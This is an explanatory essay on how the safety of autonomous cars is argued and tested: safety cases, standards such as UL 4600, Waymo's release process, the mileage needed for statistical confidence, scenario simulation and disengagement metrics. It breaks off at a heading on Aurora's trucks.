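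A second substitute is to make sure that no group of bystanders ends up worse off, even when total harm falls. According to Koopman and Widen, a European Commission ethics report recommended this in 2020. This seems to me the stronger protection, because a majority can vote to put a minority at risk, whereas a pedestrian who is safer than before has much less reason to object. Pedestrians may even welcome automated cars. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed them more favourably than drivers did.

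Neither substitute works well when the benefit comes later. If a company puts immature cars on the road so that they will improve, people on the street now bear a risk to benefit future road users. RAND's policy avoids this on average if the cars are 10 per cent safer when they are first deployed, but it does not guarantee this for any particular group. Test programmes start before anyone knows how safe the cars are, so their case for using public roads depends heavily on the safety driver.

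## How is a safety case built?

Once the safety driver leaves, a company needs a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. A case for robotaxis in Phoenix therefore doesn't cover the same cars in Minneapolis in January.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car detects pedestrians 40 metres away at night". Evidence, such as test results or an analysis of the brakes, establishes facts that bear on the claim. The argument explains why those facts support the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument as a bridge between the other two. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), of the safety company Edge Case Research, phrase the claim, argument and evidence as three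 questions: "What does safe mean?", "Why do we think it's safe?" and "Where's the data?" The second question is easy to neglect because good test results can look convincing before anyone has explained why those were the right tests.

Engineers start with a broad claim, such as "the car is safe enough to operate in its area", and split it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) explains that the reasoning in a safety case is usually inductive, so the evidence supports the conclusion without guaranteeing it.

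Many teams draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Rectangles hold the claims, which the notation calls goals. Parallelograms hold the strategies, which explain how a claim splits into smaller ones, and circles at the bottom hold the evidence. Other shapes add context and assumptions. A reader can quickly find a claim with nothing underneath it. But *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) points out that the notation gives little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough, and that teams sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made.

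### One branch, from claim to doubt

A claim a few levels down the tree might be "The car yields to pedestrians at unsignalled crossings in its area." The branch below is invented, except for its processing delays, which come from He and Shi's research car.

The terms need definitions first. "Yields" means the car slows or stops early enough for anyone on the crossing, or about to step onto it, to cross without hurrying or stepping back. Otherwise a car that stops ten centimetres from a pedestrian would count as yielding. "Its area" means a mapped set of streets, by day or night, in dry or wet weather but not in snow or ice.

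The engineers then carry out a hazard analysis, which here means asking how the car could fail to yield. Each answer leads to a sub-claim.

| What could go wrong | Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The map omits a crossing | The map contains every crossing in the area | A street survey, checked against camera recordings | Changes to the road reach the map before the cars do |
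| The sensors miss someone | The car detects people near the crossing in time to stop | Detection tests at various distances and light levels | The people in the tests resemble the people who use the crossings |
| The software wrongly predicts that someone will wait | The car slows for anyone who may cross | Recorded encounters, replayed in simulation | The recordings include children and people who hesitate |
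| A parked van hides someone | The car approaches slowly enough to stop when they appear | Measured delays and braking distances | The tyres grip as well as they did in the tests |
| A brake or computer fails | The car can still stop before the crossing | Tests in which engineers disable parts on purpose | The backup does not share the fault |

The argument that a car will yield if it avoids all five failures holds only if the list is complete. This list is incomplete because it omits the case where a car yields correctly and then pulls away while a small child is still in front of the bumper, too close for the sensors to detect. The safety case therefore also needs evidence that the list is complete, perhaps from crash records or from people who did not write it.

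The sub-claim about the parked van shows why the choice of evidence matters. Suppose the van hides a pedestrian until the car is 12 metres away. At 30 kilometres per hour, with the research car's average delay of 522 milliseconds, the car travels 4.3 metres before braking and 5 metres while braking at 7 metres per second squared, so it stops with 2.7 metres to spare. But with the slowest recorded delay, 1.4 seconds, it travels 11.7 metres before braking and hits the pedestrian at almost full speed. The average delay is therefore the wrong evidence for this sub-claim. The possible collision gives the company a reason to lower the approach speed to 20 kilometres per hour. At that speed, the car stops about 40 centimetres short of the pedestrian, even with the slowest delay and on a wet road that limits braking to 4 metres per second squared.

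A doubt can also defeat a sub-claim that has passed all its tests. Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater. In *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (2019), excerpted on Koopman's blog, Koopman, Kane and Black imagine software that has learned to use the colour of someone's shirt to predict whether they will step into the road, because of an accidental pattern in its training data. If nobody thought to vary shirt colour in the tests, the car could pass them all and still fail to slow for someone because of their shirt colour. This possibility removes the reason for trusting the tests, even though it doesn't prove that the car will fail.

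The company could repeat the tests with shirts of many colours, or digitally recolour the shirts in its recordings, and see whether the predictions change. If they do, the sub-claim about slowing fails, and so does the claim above it, which needs all five sub-claims. The company could instead make the car slow for everyone near a crossing, whatever it predicts they will do. The argument would then no longer depend on these predictions, but the car would sometimes slow for people who are only chatting on the kerb.

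### What each standard adds

Several standards help engineers build such a branch, and each covers a different part of the problem. ISO 26262 deals with harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as the failed brake or computer in the table. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how well the people involved could control the hazard. In an ordinary car, control mostly means the driver's reaction. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), Waymo's account of its method, notes that these ratings do not yet include a driverless car's own ability to control a hazard.

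ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns harm that occurs when nothing has broken, as in the Tempe crash. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or an unusual coat, that make a working system behave dangerously. They also set an acceptance criterion and estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all the safety measures. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), this requires estimating the average risk to society as well as testing single scenarios.

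ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for machine learning. As Chen and colleagues summarise it, developers have to identify hazards specific to AI, check the quality and coverage of their training and test data, and monitor the system while it runs. For the crossing, developers might have to show that the training data contain enough examples of wheelchair users and of wet nights.

ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600 apply to the whole vehicle. ISO/TS 5083 extends the two older ISO standards to automated driving at Levels 3 and 4. It covers design, testing and monitoring after launch. A draft called for an explicit acceptance criterion for every known source of harm. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) argues that the older standards are not enough at these levels and that manufacturers should use the two newer documents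 together.

UL 4600 is an American standard, first published in 2020, for judging safety cases. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) assumes that nobody supervises the driving. It also extends the case beyond the vehicle to any infrastructure, services and support that safety depends on. The case therefore includes the street survey in the table and the work of remote assistants.

UL 4600 sets no pass mark for safety, no acceptable level of risk and no required technology, according to UL's *Intent and key principles*. "We're not standardizing the product," Koopman, one of the standard's main contributors, said in Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. A company that follows the standard still has to choose among the acceptance criteria compared in the previous section, and a well-organised case can conform even if its criterion is lenient.

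### Prompts, assessors and indicators

UL 4600 contains long lists of prompts, which are topics a team must consider. Fratrik and Nneji call these "seeded hazard lists" and sum them up with the hashtag "#DidYouThinkofThat?" The lists help with the weakness in the table above, since a team can't argue about a hazard it has never thought of. The team may explain why a prompt doesn't apply, and must add hazards of its own because the lists are not exhaustive. The standard describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

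Someone independent must then assess the case, though this can mean less than a member of the public would probably expect. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a contributor, the assessor may work for the same company. They mainly check whether the case is complete and whether each claim can be traced to evidence, while experts within the development team examine the technical content. The company doesn't have to show the case to anyone outside, and the assessor's report states how far the company has met the standard without revealing the argument.

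After launch, the company uses safety performance indicators to check whether the safety case still holds. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, define an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim. "Camera one misses 1 per cent of pedestrians" is only a measurement, because whether 1 per cent is acceptable depends on what the other sensors detect. An indicator for the crossing might be that the car fails to yield in no more than one in 10,000 encounters with pedestrians. Over 20,000 encounters, the company should expect at most about two failures. One failure would not refute the claim, but six would be hard to explain as bad luck, and the company would have to find the gap in its argument.

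Wagner and Carlan distinguish lagging indicators, which count harm and near misses, from leading indicators, which can give earlier warning. One leading indicator is how often lidar detects pedestrians that the cameras missed. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the response may range from a software fix to grounding the fleet.

The indicator for the crossing misses some failures, because a car that never detected the pedestrian will not record that it failed to yield. A safety driver used to catch such mistakes. Without one, the company needs a source that does not depend on the car's own perception to count them, such as people reviewing a sample of the video, a separate and slower program that searches the recordings, or complaints from pedestrians.

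### How Waymo decides to release its software

Waymo has published more about its method than most companies. Its 2023 paper by Favarò and colleagues divides hazards into three layers. Architectural hazards come from the way the vehicle is built, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how it drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from running the service, such as an intruder getting into a car.

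For each testing method, the safety case contains two sub-claims: that the method's acceptance criterion is reasonable, and that credible evidence shows the cars meet it. For example, one programme simulates conflicts that other road users start, and compares Waymo's software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard. The software must do at least as well as the model across groups of scenarios. This programme covers only these conflicts, and only cars in working order. Other methods have to cover dangerous situations that Waymo's own car creates, which would include failing to yield at a crossing.

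Waymo writes its arguments in tables instead of diagrams. Each row states the context, the argument, the evidence, the limitations and the alternatives that the team rejected.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo considers before releasing new software. They include predicted collision rates, compliance with traffic rules, cybersecurity and how often cars stop in the wrong place. One criterion covers pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, and combines measured results with a qualitative review of notable encounters. The owner of each method reports on the release, a steering committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides.

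The board can approve a release with conditions, such as excluding dense fog from the operational design domain, introducing the software to part of the fleet first, capping the total mileage, or allowing more driving in one city than another. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although single events have blocked releases. The board weighs the twelve results by judgement because, according to Waymo, combining them into a fully quantitative total is not currently achievable.

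The safety case is written by a team of safety experts who did not develop or run the testing methods. The owners of the methods check that it describes them correctly, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. Waymo (2025) announced in November that the German certification company TÜV SÜD had audited the safety case programme over several months. The auditors read Waymo's policies, interviewed staff and checked whether teams applied the policies consistently. They confirmed that the programme followed an industry guide to assessing safety cases and an international standard for assurance arguments, ISO 15026-2. The audit is good evidence that Waymo follows a serious process but much weaker evidence that the cars are safe, since the announcement describes an audit of how the company manages its case and reports no separate verdict on the risk.

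Outsiders cannot read the arguments, the evidence or the rejected alternatives. The 2025 paper also leaves out the targets for its twelve criteria, on the grounds that industry and regulators should first agree what to measure. Many Waymo cars stalled during the San Francisco power failure, even though the company had published a criterion for improper stops and stranded cars seven months earlier, and that criterion takes the size of the fleet into account. Waymo may have set a lenient target, failed to consider the possibility of a citywide blackout, or considered it and accepted the risk. These would be different failures of a safety case, and without the missing information nobody outside the company can tell which occurred.

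### Arguing about software that nobody wrote by hand

Lee and colleagues describe classical safety engineering as a process in which designers write a precise specification and then show that the system meets it. Such systems produce the same output for the same input, and engineers understand how the parts behave. A neural network that recognises pedestrians has no such specification. Developers train it on examples and then find out what it can do. Lee and colleagues write mainly about generative AI, where it may be unclear what counts as a correct answer. Driving is easier in that respect, because a collision is clearly a failure.

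It is harder to know why the car passed a test. Koopman and his co-authors point out that it might avoid a pedestrian because its software detected them and steered away, or because a randomized planner happened to choose a clear path. The same network might also detect someone in one image but not in another that looks the same to human eyes. A hundred successful runs at a crossing support the safety claim much more strongly if the engineers can show that the car stopped because it detected the pedestrian.

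With an end-to-end network, engineers may be unable to check the table's rows on detection and prediction separately. The company can still test whether the car yields, but it loses some of the evidence about why. Retraining can also change behaviour unintentionally, so earlier test results may not apply to the new software. Wagner and Carlan propose "live" safety cases, with links that automatically flag the claims affected by a change. If one large network does most of the driving, these links would probably have to flag most of the case.

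One response is for the safety case to cover how developers built the component as well as how it performs. In AMLAS, a method that Chen and colleagues review, developers build the argument in stages, from data collection to deployment. For the crossing, they would justify their requirements for the training data, show that the data meet them, test the trained network on separate data, and then show that it works inside the car. According to Yu and colleagues, researchers have applied such methods to systems including SMIRK, an emergency braking system that uses machine learning to detect pedestrians. Chen and colleagues' main reservations are that the evidence is expensive to produce, most of the work is manual, and the method concentrates on development, with less coverage of systems that keep learning in use.

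Safety-case patterns are reusable pieces of argument with blanks for the details of a particular system. Yu and colleagues offer two for vision-language-action models that passengers can instruct in words. The first is used to argue that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the second that it accepts safe ones. A case needs both, because a car could satisfy the first pattern by refusing every instruction, including safe ones.

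Whether an instruction is dangerous depends on the situation. Telling a car to go, for example, is safe at an empty crossing but dangerous if someone is on it. Yu and colleagues therefore examine what a dangerous instruction would do in each of nine common situations, including overtaking, reversing and waiting at an intersection. They also extend the usual hazard analysis with "safe events", which record what should happen when the car obeys a safe instruction.

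The researchers tried the patterns on SimLingo, a research model that drives with a camera in the CARLA simulator. The safety case's top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, but the claim is limited to the simulator, so it can't be extended to real streets. The researchers leave ambiguous instructions and deliberate attempts to trick the car with words for later work. The patterns help a safety team see what it has to argue, but the team still has to find evidence that a network will refuse the instructions it should on a real road.

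### Can the people who write the case be trusted to doubt it?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and they may write the case after the design is finished, when problems are most expensive to fix. Favarò and colleagues also report her objection that tree diagrams present claims as if they were independent of each other.

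The crossing shows how that can go wrong. Suppose the car approaches the parked van at 22 kilometres per hour and has 12 metres in which to stop. An engineer checking delays might test the slowest delay on a dry road, where the car stops in 11.2 metres. Another checking brakes might test a wet road with the average delay, where it stops in 7.9 metres. Both could report success, but with the slowest delay on a wet road, the car needs 13.2 metres and reaches the pedestrian before it stops.

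Waymo has separate authors write the safety case and records limitations and rejected alternatives beside each argument. This probably improves the case, though the company still decides whether its own arguments are good enough. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting the argument with the first design and revising it as the car develops. According to the paper, many in the car industry still treat the argument as a final step before release. Teams that collect evidence first tend to build the argument around whatever they have. Starting the argument early can show them what evidence is missing while there is still time to change the design.

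A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The Nimrod Review, an inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers in its design. The people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the safety case as a documentation exercise. An audit that checks only whether every claim has a document attached could pass such a case.

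Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, easier to understand and written by people close to the aircraft. Safety performance indicators offer some further protection, because data from the road can show that a safety case is wrong even if everyone has stopped reading it, but they work only if someone acts on them. Any safety case for Uber's test programme would have needed the claim that operators watched the road, and Uber already had evidence that some did not.

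Another objection is that nobody can calculate how confident a reader should be in the conclusion. Suppose a case needs 100 sub-claims to be true, and experts are 95 per cent confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is about 0.6 per cent. If every doubt depends on whether one simulator is accurate, the chance could be as high as 95 per cent. The experts' figures alone don't show which result is closer to the truth, and they are usually judgements themselves. Chen and colleagues describe work that assigns probabilities to the reliability of machine-learning components, but its developers acknowledge that it needs manual work and does not fully explain how the results fit into a case for the whole vehicle.

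Koopman and Michael Wagner replied in a 2020 essay on what they call "positive trust balance" that a company has to decide whether to deploy its cars before it can measure their rate of fatal crashes. They would base the decision on whether the car is safe, as far as anyone can measure, whether the engineering was rigorous, whether the company learns from experience on the road, and whether its safety culture is transparent. This is roughly how people come to trust aircraft. But if the conclusion rests on judgement, outsiders have more reason to see the argument, and UL 4600 doesn't require companies to show it to them.

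### Looking for reasons to be wrong

Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, responds to confirmation bias by requiring the people building a safety case to search for reasons to doubt it, called defeaters. They write each defeater into the diagram next to the claim it threatens, and must either answer it or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk. The method also restricts arguments to five kinds of step, such as breaking a claim into parts or making an abstract claim more specific, and asks for "side claims" that justify each step. In the crossing example, a side claim would be that the five failures in the table are the only important ones, and the child in front of the bumper would be a defeater for that claim.

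The aim is a case that no credible new information would overturn. A team can't know that it has met this standard, because there may be a defeater that nobody has thought of. Chen and colleagues, who include an engineer from Wayve, say that the method still handles confidence, remaining doubts and confirmation bias imperfectly. They propose a systematic search through requirements, testing and operation, asking at each stage about people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. Under "measurement", for example, someone might ask whether the delay figures for the crossing include the slowest cycles. Other researchers have tried using language models to suggest defeaters. Unlike the team, a model has no career that depends on the release, but it may miss problems that its training documents also miss.

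There is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Leveson complained in 2011 that most writing on safety cases offered opinions or instructions, with hardly any data on whether they work. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, but it also moved oversight to a different agency and changed many other rules, so a later improvement could have several causes. Waymo's crash record doesn't show whether its safety case helped, because a careful company might produce both a good car and a good safety case. Favarò and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the quality of a safety argument does not show whether the driving system is good or bad.

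A better test would be to take past crashes and check whether the safety cases written beforehand had identified the hazard, and what the companies did about it. Researchers would need companies or regulators to give them access to the cases.

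## Can testing show that a car is safe before the driver is removed?

Companies can gather evidence for a safety case by driving the car a long way with a safety driver aboard and counting what goes wrong. This can work for minor crashes, but deaths are so rare that no test programme can drive far enough to compare the car's rate of fatal crashes with that of human drivers. Companies therefore also test their cars in staged emergencies and simulations, and then remove the driver from a few vehicles at a time.

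### How many miles it would take

Suppose a car causes deaths at random, at a constant rate of λ per mile. The probability that it drives n miles without a death is e^(−λn). To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below λ, a company has to drive so far that a car with that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through without a death. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives

n = −ln(0.05)/λ, or about 3/λ

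American road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. An autonomous fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

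Even a perfect result over 275 million miles would show only that the car is no worse than human drivers. If the car really is 20 per cent safer, a company would need 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing this with 95 per cent confidence, and 11 billion miles for an 80 per cent chance. The table also gives Kalra and Paddock's results for less serious events.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
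|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without any, to show the rate is no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20 per cent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A test fleet can drive a few million miles, which is enough to provide some evidence about crashes and injuries. Testing also takes fewer miles if the car is much safer than human drivers, but the usual formula becomes unreliable in that case. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The approximation has little effect on the 11-billion-mile figure, because a fleet would expect about 99 deaths over that distance. But for a car that is 80 per cent safer, the same formula gives 177 million miles, which is too low, because even a car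 that never kills anyone would need 275 million.

These calculations also treat the fatality rate of human driving as fixed. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a test lasting decades would compare the car with an outdated rate.

The assumption of a constant rate is a bigger problem, because companies keep changing the software. Suppose a company drives 275 million miles without a death but uses ten versions of its software, each for 27.5 million miles. The newest version's miles alone rule out only a rate above 10.9 deaths per 100 million miles, which is ten times the human rate. The older miles are still evidence if the new version drives much like the old ones, but the company needs other tests to show that it does, because an update that improves lane changes might also make the car slower to notice cyclists.

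### Testing situations instead of miles

Most miles are uneventful, so engineers try to test the situations in which a crash could happen, which they call scenarios. "A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van" is a general scenario, and it becomes a test once someone fixes the speeds, distances and lighting. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes a method that UN regulators are developing. It combines simulation, track tests and driving on public roads with an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring after launch. The scenarios come from crash records, expert knowledge and recordings of everyday traffic.

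Simulation can cover thousands of scenarios quickly and safely. Track tests show how real sensors and brakes perform, and supervised driving on public roads reveals situations that nobody anticipated.

A car that passes 99 per cent of its tests may still be dangerous if the other 1 per cent happens every day. To estimate risk, engineers weight each result by exposure, meaning how often the car meets the scenario:

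risk = sum over all scenarios of (exposure × probability of a crash × severity)

With invented numbers for 100 million miles, and the chance of a serious injury as the measure of severity, the calculation looks like this.

| Scenario | Encounters | Chance of a crash | Chance that the crash seriously injures someone | Serious-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in closely | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 5 per cent | 0.5 |
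| A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 per cent | 2.0 |
| Another car runs a red light | 2,000 | 1 in 200 | 15 per cent | 1.5 |
| Total | | | | 4.0 |

The car does worst in the red-light tests, but parked vehicles add more to the risk because the car meets them five times as often and those crashes are more likely to injure someone seriously. If human drivers have five serious-injury crashes over the same distance, the car appears 20 per cent safer.

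Now suppose the catalogue leaves out scooter riders who swerve off a crossing into the car's path. The car meets 500 of them, hits one in 50, and seriously injures a fifth of those it hits. These two serious-injury crashes bring the true total to six, so the car is more dangerous than human drivers. Errors in the exposure figures can make the estimate too high or too low, but a missing scenario can only make it too low, because the calculation counts its risk as zero.

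Before Waymo began driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, it reviewed 419 collisions that its simulator predicted would have happened if safety drivers had not taken over. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) reports that Waymo's existing catalogue of test scenarios did not cover 106 of them, or 25 per cent. In 46 of the 106, a vehicle left a parking spot or driveway in a way that the catalogue didn't include. Waymo added scenarios for the missing cases, but nobody can count the ones that no test driver had yet encountered.

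Pooling scenario catalogues should help. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe two European projects that connect scenario databases from different organisations, so that a developer can search them together. One is also working on ways to measure how well a set of scenarios covers a car's operational design domain. Such a measure seems as useful as the scenarios themselves, since an estimate of risk means little without some idea of which situations it leaves out.

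### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo's safety case includes tests that compare its software with NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a model of a driver who is more consistently attentive than any real one. The tests don't weight scenarios by how often they occur on the road, so they don't produce an estimated crash rate.

To build the model, Waymo had to decide when a driver's response time begins. In a laboratory, timing can start when a light comes on, but traffic hazards often develop gradually. A car waiting in a side road may creep forward before it clearly pulls out. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes the approach behind the model, which treats a driver's response as a change of belief prompted by surprising evidence. Annotators mark when the evidence begins and when it ends. People respond faster when the evidence builds up more quickly, and Waymo fitted this relationship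 to real crashes and near-crashes in which drivers were looking at the road.

The model also has to include an evasive manoeuvre. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues assume braking that reaches a deceleration of 8.3 metres per second squared in a little under 0.3 seconds. They simulate braking in a straight line, while swerving left and while swerving right. In its release tests, Waymo counts whichever of the three turns out best. This gives the model an advantage over a real driver, who has to choose without knowing the result.

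Scanlon and colleagues tested how the model and the car would do in real crashes, using records of all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. They obtained materials for 92, and an outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 without knowing that the work was for Waymo. They then excluded crashes that the Waymo car could not represent, such as those on roads outside its area or with vehicles of the wrong type, which left 72 to simulate. In 16 cases, the simulated Waymo car had to brake or swerve urgently because of what someone else did.

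| Result in the 16 emergencies | Waymo's software | Attentive-driver model |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 (75 per cent) | 10 (62.5 per cent) |
| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 93 per cent | 84 per cent |

The software also left a lower risk of serious injury than the model in all 16 cases. That is encouraging, because the model is a demanding benchmark that would itself have prevented most of these collisions. But the software prevented only two more collisions than the model, which could easily be chance, and all the authors worked at Waymo, which also built the simulator. The sample also consists of crashes that human drivers had, so it may not reveal mistakes that only software makes, and adding more such crashes would not fix this. For example, records of human crashes would have given nobody a reason to test for the tracking fault in Uber's software before the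 Tempe crash.

The comparison also begins after the emergency has started. The model of an attentive driver starts with the Waymo car's speed and position, so if the car passes a parked van too fast, the model does too. If both then hit a pedestrian who steps out, the car has done no worse than the model, and the test cannot show whether slowing down earlier would have prevented the crash.

Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and central Phoenix, 48 per cent of them with pedestrians or cyclists, and divided them into 35 groups by type of conflict. The software had to match or beat the model in each group, both in the number of collisions and in the number likely to cause serious injury, so good results with cars could not make up for bad results with pedestrians. Kusano and colleagues report that the software passed.

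Waymo sets the difficulty of this test partly by choosing how fast the model responds. It made the model respond faster in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than in conflicts with vehicles. It also concentrates on scenarios of medium difficulty, because both the car and the model would pass the easiest ones and fail the hardest. This makes the comparison efficient, but it can miss strange faults that occur in easy situations, which Kusano and colleagues leave to other tests.

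### When is a simulator good enough?

Waymo runs the software from its cars in a simulator that models the vehicle's movement and the delays in its computer. For each part of the software, the simulator uses a delay that the real part exceeds only 5 per cent of the time. This is better than using the average delay, which can make a dangerous approach speed look safe, as the pedestrian crossing example showed. When Waymo ran the same tests about ten times, the results in each group of scenarios barely changed. Repeatable results can still be wrong, so Waymo also compares the simulator with reality.

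Before launching each new driverless service, Waymo repeats about 70 of the simulated scenarios on a track, with soft dummies in place of pedestrians and cyclists. A safety driver sits behind the wheel but lets the car hit the dummy if the software fails to stop. The simulator must predict at least as many collisions as occur on the track. In most runs, the simulated car must also be at least as far along as the real one at each moment, so that the simulator doesn't exaggerate how quickly the car slows down.

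That is a sensible check, but it covers about half a per cent of the scenarios. It also cannot cover collisions with other vehicles, because these would endanger the people in the cars. Conflicts with vehicles make up the other 52 per cent of the catalogue.

Sensors are harder to simulate than brakes. A simulated pedestrian who looks realistic to an engineer may still be easier or harder for a neural network to detect than a real one. Waymo avoids some of this problem by building most of its scenarios from sensor data recorded on a track. But if new software brakes earlier than the car that made the recording, the sensors would be in a different position, and the simulator has to work out what they would have detected from there.

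Some scenarios are too dangerous to record, particularly at motorway speeds or with heavy trucks, so engineers have to generate all the sensor data. Kusano and colleagues say that relying heavily on such scenarios requires realistic, validated sensor simulation. Op den Camp and de Gelder would require validation of every tool used in a safety case, including the programs that select the scenarios.

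Language models can now help write test scenarios. In a 2026 system from the University of York, Hodge and colleagues give a language model a description of an autonomous system, its requirements and its surroundings. The model generates a scenario, a second model checks it for problems, and a simulator runs the revised version. The results determine whether the next scenario is similar or new. The system runs on a laptop and finds a larger number of rare, difficult cases than the simpler methods the researchers compared it with.

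Random sampling is a poor way to find new problems because most random scenarios are ordinary. A search can generate scenarios that the catalogue lacks, but nobody knows how often they occur on the road, and a risk estimate needs that frequency. A search that keeps changing its scenarios also makes it hard to tell whether new software is better than old. Waymo compares software versions on a fixed set of scenarios and searches for new problems separately, which seems the right way to use both.

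Simulation is more convincing when it finds a fault than when it finds none. Hodge and colleagues cite research in which even a crude simulator exposed bugs in a robot's navigation software. Engineers can check a suspected fault on a track. A clean result is good evidence only if the simulator is accurate in every scenario that matters, including those in which nobody has compared it with a real car.

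### Counting takeovers

One measure of progress in supervised driving on public roads is the number of disengagements per mile. A disengagement is an occasion when the automated system stops driving and the safety driver takes over. The measure is imperfect because the count depends on the drivers' caution and on where the company tests, as well as on the quality of the software.

Suppose one company tells its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble. They do so 100 times in 10,000 miles, and one of those takeovers prevents a crash. Another company's drivers wait longer and take over ten times over the same distance, preventing five crashes. The second company has a tenth as many disengagements, although its software would have crashed five times as often. If regulators or investors reward a low count, a company can lower its count by telling drivers to wait longer, which makes the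 tests more dangerous, or by moving the tests to quieter streets.

It is more useful to ask what would have happened if the driver had done nothing. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains how Waymo estimates this with a simulator, which continues the drive with the software still in control. If the car's path would cross that of another road user, a model of human behaviour predicts how that person would brake or swerve. For example, when the simulated car slows for a pedestrian near a crossing, the simulated driver behind can slow down too.

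Over 6.1 million miles in 2019, according to Scanlon and colleagues, Waymo recorded 18 actual contacts with other road users or objects and 29 simulated ones. If the simulations are right, safety drivers prevented about 62 per cent of contacts. Tesla's figures lack an estimate of this share. Waymo's is rough, and it applies to trained staff and to contacts with a low risk of injury. Counting only actual contacts would have made the cars look more than twice as safe as they would have been without safety drivers.

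### Removing the driver in stages

A company that has done all this still doesn't know how often its car will kill someone. By removing the driver in stages, it can limit the harm if the car is less safe than expected. It typically starts with a few empty vehicles, then carries employees, and later opens rides to the public and expands to more streets, higher speeds or worse weather. GeekRadar reports that Nuro and Uber plan to follow this order in the San Francisco Bay Area, with employees as the first passengers.

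Suppose the tests missed a fault that makes the cars ten times as deadly as human drivers. If each car drives 50,000 miles a year, a fleet of ten would kill about 0.05 people in the first year on average, and a fleet of a thousand would kill more than five. Starting with a small fleet gives the company a chance to find the fault while the expected harm is still low.

However, a small fleet provides very little evidence about deaths. Half a million miles without a death rules out only a death rate above about 600 per 100 million miles, or 550 times the human rate. The company has to judge safety from more common events, such as hard braking, near misses and cars that stop in the wrong place. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot schemes of this kind in 2016, along with regulations that governments would revise as evidence arrived. They thought developers, insurers, governments and consumers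 should share liability.

Expanding to a new area also reduces the value of earlier evidence. Waymo's first driverless service was in the suburbs around Chandler. When it prepared for San Francisco and central Phoenix, its cars encountered eight to nine times as many pedestrians, and crowds were 50 times more common in San Francisco than in Chandler. Waymo added tests in which someone breaks away from a crowd or jumps from the back of a delivery truck, situations about which the miles driven around Chandler provided little evidence.

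### Aurora's trucks

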